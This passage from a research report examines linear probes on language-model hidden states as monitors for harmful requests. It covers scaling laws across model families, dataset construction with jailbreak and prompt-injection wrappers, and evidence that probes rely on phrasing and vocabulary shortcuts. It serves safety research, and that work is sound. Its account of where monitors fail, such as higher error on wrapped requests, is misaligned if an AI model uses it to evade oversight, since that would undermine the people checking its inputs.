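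L = t₁ − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and the sum covers every later label yᵢ, using the probe trained on the blocks before it.

Suppose we split 400 requests into blocks of 100, 100 and 200. On model A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for every request in the second block and 0.95 for every request in the third, for a total of 147 bits. On model B, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.95, for a total of 201 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the boundary was easier to find on model A.

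On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). As expected, though, the code was shorter for the real tags (about 173,000 bits) than for the random ones (about 302,000). Code length also varied less than accuracy when they changed the probe's settings. But a short code can reflect either a better final boundary or one that takes fewer labels to learn, so code length doesn't replace final error as a measure. Wu and Wei computed no code lengths and ran no control tasks, but their pairs share most of their words, which limits what a probe can gain by memorising words.

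Researchers can also run the requests through an untrained model with the same architecture but random parameters. Any separation in that model comes from the text and the architecture. If probes on untrained models improve with size as much as probes on trained ones, the improvement isn't evidence that larger models learn more about harm. Accuracy can be a poor measure for this test, since Voita and Titov note that it isn't substantially higher for trained models than for random ones. Earlier work that Hewitt and Liang cite found a clearer difference when the probes had fewer training examples.

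### Probe capacity and choice of layer

The table gives the number of weights in a one-layer and an all-layer probe for each Qwen2.5 model. It also shows which layer worked best for Wu and Wei's last-token probe on true and false statements, and how much the error rose when the probe used the last layer instead.

| Parameters | Hidden width (one-layer weights) | Layers | All-layer weights | Best layer | Extra error at last layer |
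|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 896 | 24 | 21,504 | 16 | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,536 | 28 | 43,008 | 18 | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 2,048 | 36 | 73,728 | 27 | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 3,584 | 28 | 100,352 | 19 | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 5,120 | 48 | 245,760 | 31 | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 5,120 | 64 | 327,680 | 45 | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 8,192 | 80 | 655,360 | 64 | 0.018 |

The all-layer probe is thus about 30 times larger on the biggest model than on the smallest. Even so, with a million labels, it showed a smaller gap between model sizes than the last-token probe did. On true and false statements, its AUROC was higher than the last-token probe's by 0.08 on the smallest model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest. With 10,000 labels, it was ahead only on the three largest models, which widened the gap between sizes. A comparison should therefore use more than one kind of probe.

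More layers also give a researcher more chances to find one that scores well by luck. Suppose that each layer's measured AUROC includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If all layers are equally good, picking the highest score will overstate AUROC by about 0.019 with 24 layers and 0.024 with 80. Errors in neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, so the real difference is probably smaller. Scoring the chosen layer on a separate test set removes this inflation. Wu and Wei also limited the search to the same five relative depths at every Qwen2.5 size, so they tried no more layers in larger models than in smaller ones.

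The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Using the last layer for every model would be unfair because it adds 0.084 to the smallest model's error and only 0.018 to the largest's, which inflates the apparent benefit of size by 0.066. Using layer 16 for every model would be no better, because that layer is two-thirds of the way through the smallest model but only a fifth of the way through the largest.

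The number of layers doesn't account for the whole size effect. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, on six datasets. The last-token probe had a lower error on the larger model in all 18 comparisons, typically 0.60 times its error on the smaller model. For the all-layer probe, the typical ratio was 0.70.

### Ceilings and label counts

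An easy test can hide a real improvement. Llorente-Saguer's probes averaged an AUROC of 0.982 on small models, so larger models could gain at most 0.018. Many publicly available safety datasets are also too easy. Wu and Wei tried 14 of them on Qwen2.5 7B, and half gave an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labels.

AUROC can also make steady progress look as if it is levelling off. Suppose four models of increasing size score 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.975. The gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025, but the error (1 − AUROC) halves each time, from 0.20 to 0.025. Plotting the error on a log scale makes equal proportional improvements look equal. The tuned Qwen3.5 models in the previous section improved only from 0.987 to 0.995 between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, but their error fell by more than half, from 0.013 to 0.005.

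Errors this small are sensitive to mistakes in the test labels. If 2% of the labels in each class are wrong, even a perfect detector of harm will have an AUROC of only 0.98. When several large models level off at the same error, mislabeled examples may be the reason. In Wu and Wei's harmful-request dataset, an automated check disagreed with at least one label in 5.26% of pairs, mostly because a request labeled harmful seemed too mild or unclear.

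Giving every model the same number of labels can also mislead. On harmful requests, the all-layer probe needed 790 labels to reach an error of 0.05 for Qwen2.5 72B. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it needed 3,200 labels to reach 0.15 and 560,000 to reach 0.10. A study that stopped at 1,000 labels would underestimate how well the small model's hidden states can separate harmful from harmless requests.

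A fair comparison plots error against the number of labels for each model, ideally until the curves flatten. The final error shows how separable the classes are, and the number of labels needed to reach it shows how easily the probe finds the boundary. A larger model may do better on either or both, and Wu and Wei fit a separate law to each measure.

### Training differences

Two released models rarely differ only in size. Developers may use different data or train one model for longer. They may also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. This could teach the small model distinctions it wouldn't have learned from ordinary text, and so make size appear less important. Extra safety training for the larger model could make size appear more important.

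The amount of training can matter more than a fourfold difference in size. Wu and Wei probed unfinished versions of OLMo 3 using true and false statements. The 7-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model. The 32-billion-parameter model still had an error of 0.177 after 15,000 steps. Comparing the finished small model with the unfinished large one would make larger models look worse at separating true from false statements.

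Later training also affects the result. With 100,000 labels, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of base models of the same size. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model would therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

Comparing models within one family avoids some of these differences, but not all. In Wu and Wei's study, for example, the final OLMo 3 models were an ordinary instruction-following model at 7 billion parameters and a reasoning model at 32 billion. Two sizes are also too few to estimate a trend reliably. Among the six pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, the estimated change in error per doubling of size ranged from a fall of about a third to a rise of 6%. Every run of three or more neighbouring sizes showed a fall, and the estimates became stable once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. These estimates come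 from tests on true and false statements, so harmful requests might need a wider or narrower range of sizes.

### Word-only and text-embedding baselines

A word-only classifier counts the words in each request and learns which ones go with each label. It doesn't use the model's hidden states, so its score is the same whatever the model's size. Wu and Wei's version uses single words and adjacent pairs of words, and gives less weight to those that appear in many requests. On the 14 public datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. If such a classifier scores 0.95 while the probes improve from 0.94 to 0.97 as models grow, vocabulary alone could account for most of the probes' performance.

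This baseline is useful even for carefully matched pairs. In Wu and Wei's collection of about 523,000 pairs, the number with the word "own" only in the harmless request originally exceeded the number with it only in the harmful request by 14,815. Editing reduced the difference to 5,988.

A text-embedding baseline is harder to beat, because an embedding model turns a whole text into one vector that captures much of its meaning. The researcher fits a linear classifier to these vectors and compares it with the probe at each model size, keeping the embedding model the same. If a probe beats this baseline, it is using information that the general-purpose vector lacks or makes harder to extract. A tie would show that the information isn't special to the model under study. It wouldn't show that the probe relies on superficial cues, because the embedding may itself separate harmful from harmless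 meanings.

### Checklist for claims that separability grows with size

- Do the scores come from new requests, with no near-copies in the fitting data?
- Does the larger model keep its advantage when the hidden states have equal dimensions?
- Does the study report control tasks and untrained models at every size?
- Did the researchers search the same relative depths in each model, without using the test set to choose?
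- Is the test hard enough for the smallest model to leave room for improvement, and are its labels accurate enough to measure the largest?
- Do the error curves flatten, or might the smaller models just need more labels?
- Are there at least three sizes from one family, at the same stage of training and preferably spanning a factor of ten?
- Do the probes beat both a word-only classifier and a text-embedding baseline?

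## How separability changes as models grow

Before 2026, researchers had compared probes across model sizes only on a small scale. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) found that safety concepts appear as directions in hidden states, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found such a direction for true and false statements. According to Wu and Wei, both papers covered more than one model size, but each used only one model family and neither varied the number of labels. Marks and Tegmark also tested only one property. In another early study, researchers read places and times from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and got better results from the larger ones.

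These comparisons suggest that larger models are easier to read, but they don't show how quickly this improves with size, or whether harm follows the same trend as truth or geography. To measure this, Wu and Wei (October 2026) probed 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3. For every model and dataset, they trained both the last-token probe and the all-layer probe on ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and ran each combination three times with different training examples. The numbers below are for the all-layer probe unless stated otherwise.

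### Building a test that stays hard

Wu and Wei built six datasets from minimal pairs because many public datasets were too easy, as the previous section described, and none of the 14 they examined most closely was large enough for a run with 100,000 labels. Each new dataset has up to a million training labels and 36,000 test examples.

Two of the six concern facts. Truth pairs a true statement with a false one, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". In Sycophancy, a user makes these statements and the assistant always agrees, so the label depends on whether the statement is false. Policy violation shows the same content with two different rules, only one of which the content breaks, so a probe that detected only how harmful the content is would do no better than guessing.

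General harm is the dataset closest to the subject of this report, and it also supplies the requests for Jailbreak and Prompt injection. It starts from 183,660 harmful requests from 31 public sources. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrote each request as a person might type it, then wrote a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. The median pair differs by seven words, and only 15% of pairs differ by three or fewer, so calling the pairs "minimal" slightly overstates their similarity.

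A program rejected any pair whose harmful request contained a giveaway word such as "illegal" or "scam". It also rejected pairs whose harmless request contained wording about avoiding detection, such as "quietly". The first rule removes obvious cues, but the second can add new ones, since "quietly" may now occur only in harmful requests.

To cancel cues like this, Wu and Wei tracked, for each word, the number of pairs in which it appeared only in the harmful request minus the number in which it appeared only in the harmless one. When the difference reached 30 pairs, they added the word to a list for Claude to use on the other side in later pairs. The list updated every minute while Claude was writing. Claude could also use a listed word in both requests, as with "own" in a pair about taking cash from an account that people "do not own" or "jointly own".

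The ledger did not keep every word balanced. By the end, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. A later round of edits cut the excess to 7,377 out of 522,671 pairs. This is a weak cue, and a classifier that looked only for "never" would have an AUROC of about 0.507. But many weak cues can add up, and a ledger of words and word pairs can't balance tone. In one test pair, the harmful request asks for a story in which an owner starves a dog for soiling the floor. The harmless request asks for one in which the owner works out why the dog does it and fixes the routine. A probe that responded to cheerfulness rather than harm would still classify this pair correctly.

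Claude wrote both the harmful and the harmless request in every pair, so any habit it has when writing the harmless ones appears in both the training and test sets. Wu and Wei did not test these probes on requests from another writer, so nobody knows how much of the measured separation would remain on such requests.

The train-test split also makes General harm easier than it looks. Both requests of a pair always go into the same set, but each original request produced more than two pairs on average, so a test pair may closely resemble a training pair made from the same original request. The split for Truth is stricter because it holds out whole types of fact. For example, a probe tested on statements about given names was not trained on any.

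For Jailbreak, both requests in a pair go inside the same wrapper. Wu and Wei used 257 public templates, such as role-play personas, and four encodings that disguise the request's letters or word order, with about one example in five using an encoding. Every example ends with the same refusal from the assistant, so the label can't be inferred from the wrapper or the reply. Prompt injection examples are built the same way, but with the request hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

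Jailbreak may also have a flaw. Its templates run to 4,000 characters, but the all-layer probe reads at most 512 tokens of each example. Truncating a long template might remove the request itself, and then no probe could tell the two versions apart. Wu and Wei don't report how often this happens.

### Error and model size

With a million labels, the probe error (1 − AUROC) on all six datasets roughly follows a power law:

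E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. A is the predicted error for a model with 1 billion parameters, and α determines how steeply the error falls as models grow.

On Truth, with Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling in size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, which is a reduction of about 14%. The formula gives an error of about 0.17 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.058 at 72 billion, a little over seven doublings later. The measured errors were 0.18 and 0.056.

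Those figures are for true and false statements and can't be used as estimates for harm. Wu and Wei fitted separate constants for each dataset, and the table gives the constants for Qwen2.5. The last three columns show the errors calculated from the formula using each model's exact parameter count. The measured errors are within 0.023 of these values, and within 0.012 for General harm.

| Dataset | A | α | Error multiplier per doubling | Error at 0.5 billion | Error at 7 billion | Error at 72 billion |
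|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 0.75 | 0.154 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.89 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.064 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.87 | 0.199 | 0.113 | 0.071 |

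How much size helps depends on the kind of test, and it helps most with plain harmful requests. Halving the error takes a model about 5 times larger on plain harmful requests, about 28 times larger on Jailbreak, and about 72 times larger on Policy violation. The largest model's error on wrapped requests (0.071) is about the same as the smallest model's error on bare ones (0.072). Some of the large gap between wrapped and bare requests may come from the encodings and the 512-token cut.

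Policy violation fits the line least well. Wu and Wei suspect the reason is its labels, which mix human votes, listed categories and the judgements of language models. The task also differs from the others because the probe has to combine a piece of content with a rule. A model could represent the content's harm well without making that combination easy to read.

The fitted error on General harm at 72 billion parameters is only 0.009, which is somewhat suspicious. Wu and Wei kept the 5.26% of pairs in which an automated check had disputed a label. If the check were right about all of these pairs, and every mistake were a harmless request labelled harmful, a perfect detector of harm would still have an error of about 0.026.

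One innocent explanation is that AUROC depends only on ranking, and a mildly harmful request can still score above nearly all the harmless ones. But a probe that detected some trace of which side Claude was writing would also produce this result, and the error rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Both probes gain capacity as the model grows, but this is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Wu and Wei fitted the law separately for every combination of six datasets and five model families. The error fell with model size in all 30 combinations for both probes, and in 22 of them it fell more steeply for the last-token probe, which has far fewer weights. Greater capacity could still contribute, because the last-token probe grows too.

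The error also didn't level off within the range Wu and Wei tested. They fitted formulas that allow for a minimum error no model can get below, and the estimated minimum was zero on five datasets and at most 0.002 on Policy violation. They tested seven sizes of one model family, up to 72 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens in larger models.

They also refitted the laws to the share of positive examples a probe misses when it flags 1% of negative ones. On a subset of the datasets that included General harm and Jailbreak, these fits were about as close as those for AUROC. The trend is therefore not specific to AUROC, which matters to anyone who must run a monitor at a fixed false-alarm rate.

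### Error and the number of labels

E(N) describes what a probe can reach with plenty of labels, and Wu and Wei call this the floor. With fewer labels the error lies somewhere between the floor and 0.5, which is guessing. Their second law describes the descent:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels and B is a constant fitted to each dataset and family. With no labels, the fraction on the right equals 1 and the error is 0.5. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches the floor. The error is halfway between 0.5 and the floor when D = B/√N. A model four times larger therefore needs half as many labels to get halfway, and its floor is also lower.

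On Truth, Wu and Wei first fitted the halfway point separately for each Qwen2.5 model. It fell from 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters to 240 at 72 billion, but not steadily, since the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 2,100 labels and the 3-billion one only 980. The law replaces all seven fitted values with a single constant, B = 3,400, which puts the halfway points of the smallest and largest models at about 4,900 and 400. It correctly predicts that larger models tend to need fewer labels, but it makes the decline look more regular than it is.

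For General harm, B is only 112. The halfway point comes after about 160 labels for the smallest model and 13 for the largest, which is fewer than any probe in the study received. However, this form of the law fits General harm badly. Qwen2.5 7B needed 920 labels to reach an error of 0.10, while the formula predicts an error of about 0.04 with that many labels.

A version with one more constant does much better. It replaces the fraction with

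B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

where g controls the steepness of the descent. Wu and Wei use this version for the last-token probe, and it also fits the all-layer probe on General harm, with B = 53 and g = 0.42. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 920 labels it gives 0.10, which matches the measurement. The average deviation across all models and numbers of labels falls from 0.040 to 0.012.

Because g is low, the curve falls quickly at first and then slowly. Under the simple law, achieving 90% of the total drop takes nine times as many labels as achieving half of it. With g at 0.42, it takes about 180 times as many. So a few dozen labels are enough to find a rough boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but refining it takes many more. Sibling pairs may explain part of the slow later improvement, since a larger training set is more likely to contain a sibling of any given test pair.

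The reduction in labels needed with a larger model also looks smaller for harm than for truth. When Wu and Wei estimated the exponent of N from the data, instead of fixing it at one half, they got 0.51 on Truth, 0.40 on Jailbreak and 0.32 on General harm. With an exponent of 0.32, quadrupling model size reduces the number of labels needed to get halfway by about a third. This estimate is rough because it uses the simple form, which fits General harm badly.

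Wrappers increase the number of labels needed far more. To reach an error of 0.10, the 72-billion-parameter model needed 120 labels on bare requests and 20,000 on wrapped ones. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 920 on bare requests and didn't reach 0.10 on wrapped ones even with a million.

### How much depends on the family

The constants differ a lot between model families. On Truth, doubling a model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. Some of this spread is noise, because some families cover a narrow range of sizes. The largest Ministral model is only 3.6 times the size of the smallest, and OLMo has just two sizes, so a line always fits its points perfectly. The slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are harder to dismiss as noise, because they fall outside the range Wu and Wei found when they fitted similarly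 narrow slices of Qwen2.5.

Newer models can also be much easier to read than older ones of the same size. By the fitted lines, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has an error on Truth of about 0.055, slightly below the 0.058 of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The changes between the two generations reduced error by about as much as a roughly eightfold increase in parameters. Parameter count is therefore a useful guide to how easy a model is to read only within a family.

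Across combinations of dataset and model family, α ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. It was lowest for Policy violation on Gemma 4, where doubling model size removes less than 3% of the error. Larger models did better in all 30 combinations, but in some the difference is too small to matter in practice.

Work by other researchers supports the idea that the signal isn't confined to one model family, although it provides less evidence about size. Khatri (2026) reports in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* that Khatri and Chan's *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?* (2026) reproduced safety probes across model families and found that hidden states for prompts hardly changed with batch size, the number of requests a computer processes together. Khatri then measured this kind of numerical noise in more detail on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the batch size or the precision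 of the arithmetic moved a probe's accuracy on prompts by at most 0.47 percentage points. These probes classified film reviews and spam, not harm, but noise on that scale could hardly produce a trend as large as the one on General harm.

### Predicting a larger model

Wu and Wei tested the law on models left out of the fit. They fitted E(N) to the smallest models in a family, using at least three, and predicted the error of the next larger one. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions fell within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

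A margin of 0.02 is lenient when the error itself is 0.01. On General harm, for example, a guess of 0.02 for the 72-billion-parameter model would count as correct. Wu and Wei therefore also scored predictions by relative error, and compared them with the assumption that the next model has the same error as the last. The law came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, while the no-change assumption did so in 49%. The advantage is moderate because the error seldom changes much between neighbouring sizes.

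The evidence is more convincing for predictions about much larger models. The law used results from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to predict the error at 72 billion, and was within 0.02 in 73% of cases, compared with 18% for the no-change assumption. Whole learning curves were harder to predict. For the two largest models, only 39% of the predictions across all numbers of labels were within 0.02.

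The laws can also help a developer who wants a lower error choose between labelling more examples and monitoring a larger model. The two options were compared by multiplying parameters by labels. In 45 cases where one option had a clearly lower total, using the laws led to the right choice in 33. The best of the other rules, which is to move to a larger model once the current learning curve flattens, was right in 26. This measure leaves out what people charge for labelling, which in many projects would be the main expense.

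### Chat models, mixture-of-experts models and longer training

The laws were fitted on base models, but deployed assistants are chat models. Wu and Wei probed the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, though only on Truth, with the last-token probe and up to 100,000 labels. The power law still held, with α at 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the base models. But the chat models had lower errors at every size, and the laws fitted on base models overestimated those errors by 0.084 on average. Anyone applying the law to a chat model therefore has to refit its constants.

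In OLMo 3, most of the improvement came by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when errors on Truth were within 0.002 of the final chat models' errors. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.111 for the base model to 0.096 for the final chat model at 7 billion parameters, and from 0.072 to 0.062 at 32 billion. Two newer chat models, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B, did not show this improvement. Their errors were about 0.005 higher than the base models' trend line predicts.

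This report also needs the same experiment on General harm, which is missing. Models learn to refuse during this later training, so it might sharpen the boundary between harmful and harmless requests more than the boundary between true and false statements. Or it might mostly change what the model does with a boundary that the base model already had. We can't tell which from results on Truth.

On Truth, two mixture-of-experts models had errors matching those of dense models sized between their active and total parameter counts. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active had an error of 0.044, which matches a model with about 13 billion parameters on the line for dense Qwen3.5 models. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion total and 4 billion active had an error of 0.071, which corresponds to about 15 billion. Two models are too few to determine whether the law should use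 total or active parameters.

Longer training also lowers the error, and the last stages of a base model's training lower it more than one might expect from their length. At the end of OLMo 3's first stage, the error on Truth was 0.151 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.103 for the 32-billion model. The later stages cut these to 0.111 and 0.072, a fall of about 30%. On the Qwen2.5 line for the same probe, a fall of that size would take a model more than three times larger. Wu and Wei suggest that a fuller law would include training length as well as size.

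### Why small models can still score almost perfectly

Llorente-Saguer's probes, fitted on 200 requests, averaged an AUROC of 0.982 on models with around 1 billion parameters. Wu and Wei's fit for General harm gives a 1-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model an AUROC of about 0.95 with a million labels. With 200 labels, the version that fits General harm better gives only about 0.78.

The two results are compatible because they come from very different requests. Most of Llorente-Saguer's harmless requests were everyday instructions, which differ from the harmful ones in topic, vocabulary and purpose. A probe can separate the two using any one of these differences, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes trained on such data learn surface patterns. In General harm, the harmless requests share most of their words with harmful ones. The contrast in requests probably doesn't explain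 the whole gap, because the probes also differ, and the all-layer probe does relatively poorly with few labels.

Under the law, an easy dataset has a small A but can still have a large α. The small rise in AUROC among Llorente-Saguer's tuned Qwen3.5 models corresponds to an α of roughly 0.4, which matches the α for Qwen2.5 on General harm. This match means little because the base models in the same experiment showed no steady trend.

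When models are tested on different datasets, a difference in their probe scores may come from the datasets rather than from model size. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes had an F1 score of 99.1 on plain requests from WildJailbreak, but 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. The model and probe design were the same for all three datasets, so model size can't explain the gap. BeaverTails does label answers, while WildJailbreak labels requests. The probes were also six-layer networks, so their scores don't measure linear separability. Still, comparing a small model on WildJailbreak with a large one on BeaverTails could wrongly suggest that harmful requests become harder to separate from harmless ones as models grow.

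## Whether probes read harmful intent or only a sensitive topic

Harmful requests usually concern sensitive topics such as weapons, drugs or fraud, and most harmless requests don't. A probe that responded only to the topic would therefore do well on many test sets. To find out whether a probe responds to topic or intent, a researcher has to vary the two separately, as in these four requests.

| | Harmful intent | Harmless intent |
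|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive topic** | "Which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home?" | "How do cashiers spot a forged twenty pound note?" |
| **Ordinary topic** | "My ex-wife moved so I couldn't find her. Which street is this photo of her house on?" | "Which beach is this holiday photo of?" |

A probe that responded only to topic would score both banknote requests high and both photo requests low, while one that responded only to intent would score the two requests on the left high. Either probe would separate the printer request from the beach question, so a test with only those two kinds of request can't show whether a probe responds to topic or intent. Tests that compare AdvBench with Alpaca use almost only those two kinds.

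A real probe may respond to both sensitive topics and harmful intent. Suppose a sensitive topic adds 3 to the score and harmful intent adds 1. The printer request then scores 4, the cashier question 3, the request about the ex-wife 1 and the beach question 0. With a threshold of 2, the probe classifies the printer and beach requests correctly, but it wrongly flags the cashier question and misses the request about the ex-wife. Within each topic, it still gives the harmful request the higher score.

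Researchers call requests like the cashier question hard negatives because they are harmless but resemble harmful requests in words or topic. Most tests of what probes read rely on hard negatives, and harmful requests about ordinary subjects get much less attention.

Intent here means the intent that the wording expresses. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label as h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I is the person's actual intent and C is the context, such as whether they are authorised. The hidden states of a request depend only on the text, so no probe on the request can tell a forger from a police trainer if both send exactly the same words.

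### Shortcuts in phrasing and vocabulary

In *False Sense of Security* (released in 2025 and published in *Findings of ACL 2026*), Wang, Wei and colleagues make the most direct case against these probes. They fitted probes to the last token's hidden state in the final layer. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the training and test requests came from the same datasets. They then fitted probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset and tested them on unseen datasets. The table shows the share of each new dataset that the probes flagged as harmful when the harmful training requests came from BeaverTailsEval. A good probe would have high numbers in the first two columns and a low number in the last.

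| Model | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |

Probes did not consistently improve with model size. In the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model's probe caught fewer harmful requests, and in Qwen2.5 the middle-sized model's probe did best. When the harmful training requests came from another dataset, ForbiddenQuestions, the probes did even worse, catching between 0% and 7.5% of HarmBench requests.

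A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these failures, because in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A likely cause is that the probes learned to tell questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of instructions, and Dolly contains both. Llorente-Saguer's probes, which were trained on instructions for both harmful and harmless requests, caught about 60% of HarmBench requests at a 1% false-alarm rate.

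Wang and colleagues tested the role of phrasing by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. The replacement had removed both the sensitive topic and the harmful intent, so the probes were responding to something else.

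GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned requests, keeping their innocent content but changing the original phrasing. After this change, the Qwen2.5 14B probe correctly classified 99.8% of the cleaned AdvBench requests as harmless, up from 26.4%, and the Gemma 3 4B probe correctly classified 82.7%, up from 24.4%. The probes had therefore used phrasing as a shortcut. They also used alarming vocabulary as a shortcut, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

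*False Sense of Security* also includes a word-count baseline, which scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%, on test requests from the same datasets. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate those datasets, but this doesn't show that the probes rely on it. The cleaned requests are stronger evidence because the researchers changed their content and checked how the probes' output changed.

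Even those results apply only to probes trained on data with no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so training did not penalize a probe for relying on phrasing. The experiments do not show whether the hidden states also contain a signal about intent that a probe could learn from better data.

### Tests that defeat keyword matching

XSTest, which was designed to measure over-refusal, offers better data for this purpose. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including homonyms, figurative language, definitions and questions about historical events, and 200 harmful counterparts that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with "How can I kill a person?"

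Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes on XSTest itself. Tsatsos split the prompts into eight groups, keeping each harmless type with its harmful counterpart, then fitted a probe on seven groups, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for every group. A probe therefore couldn't score well by memorising which uses of "kill" are harmless.

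He compared the probes with classifiers given only the text. The best classifier used counts of three- to five-character sequences. The probes beat it in all eight groups for all four models, by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on average.

A second test used OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark. Tsatsos took 1,319 of its prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process judged harmless, and 655 that it judged toxic. The probes were fitted without these prompts. The last two columns show how many prompts each probe flagged at its default threshold, a 50% estimated probability of harm.

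| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmful-sounding harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | | |

On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over text shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so sounding harmful clearly raises a prompt's score. But they flagged toxic prompts about twice as often as harmless prompts that sound harmful, which suggests that they respond to more than how a prompt sounds. There is some uncertainty in these results because the moderation process that labeled the prompts can misjudge borderline ones.

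Beating a text classifier on XSTest is also limited evidence that a probe reads intent. The two prompts about killing share a word, but one is about computers and the other is about murder. A probe that recognised topics but not intent would still classify both correctly. Some XSTest prompt types keep the topic fixed, but the test as a whole mainly rules out keyword matching.

Wu and Wei's minimal pairs control for topic more tightly. The two requests in a pair usually share most of their subject matter, so a probe that read only topic would score them similarly and have an AUROC not far above 0.5. Wu and Wei's low errors on General harm are thus the best evidence that hidden states can separate requests by more than broad topic, although the doubts about using one writer for both sides still apply. Most probes are also not trained on so many labels of exactly the right kind.

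*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports probes with an AUROC above 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data, and about 0.9 in both early and final layers. These results show that the signal is widely available within a model, but they are weaker evidence that the probes detect intent. A topic detector could score as well unless the harmless requests cover the same subjects as the harmful ones.

### Reusing a probe on a successor model

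Tsatsos mainly wanted to find out whether a probe fitted on a base model still works on models made from it. For each base model, he tested the developer's chat version and a reasoning version that DeepSeek had made by distillation, using 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

Tsatsos measured the angle between each successor's mean-difference direction and the base model's. It was 30.5° to 35.1° for the distilled models and 17.1° to 33.6° for the chat models. Yet when the base model's probe was applied unchanged to the successors, its AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models.

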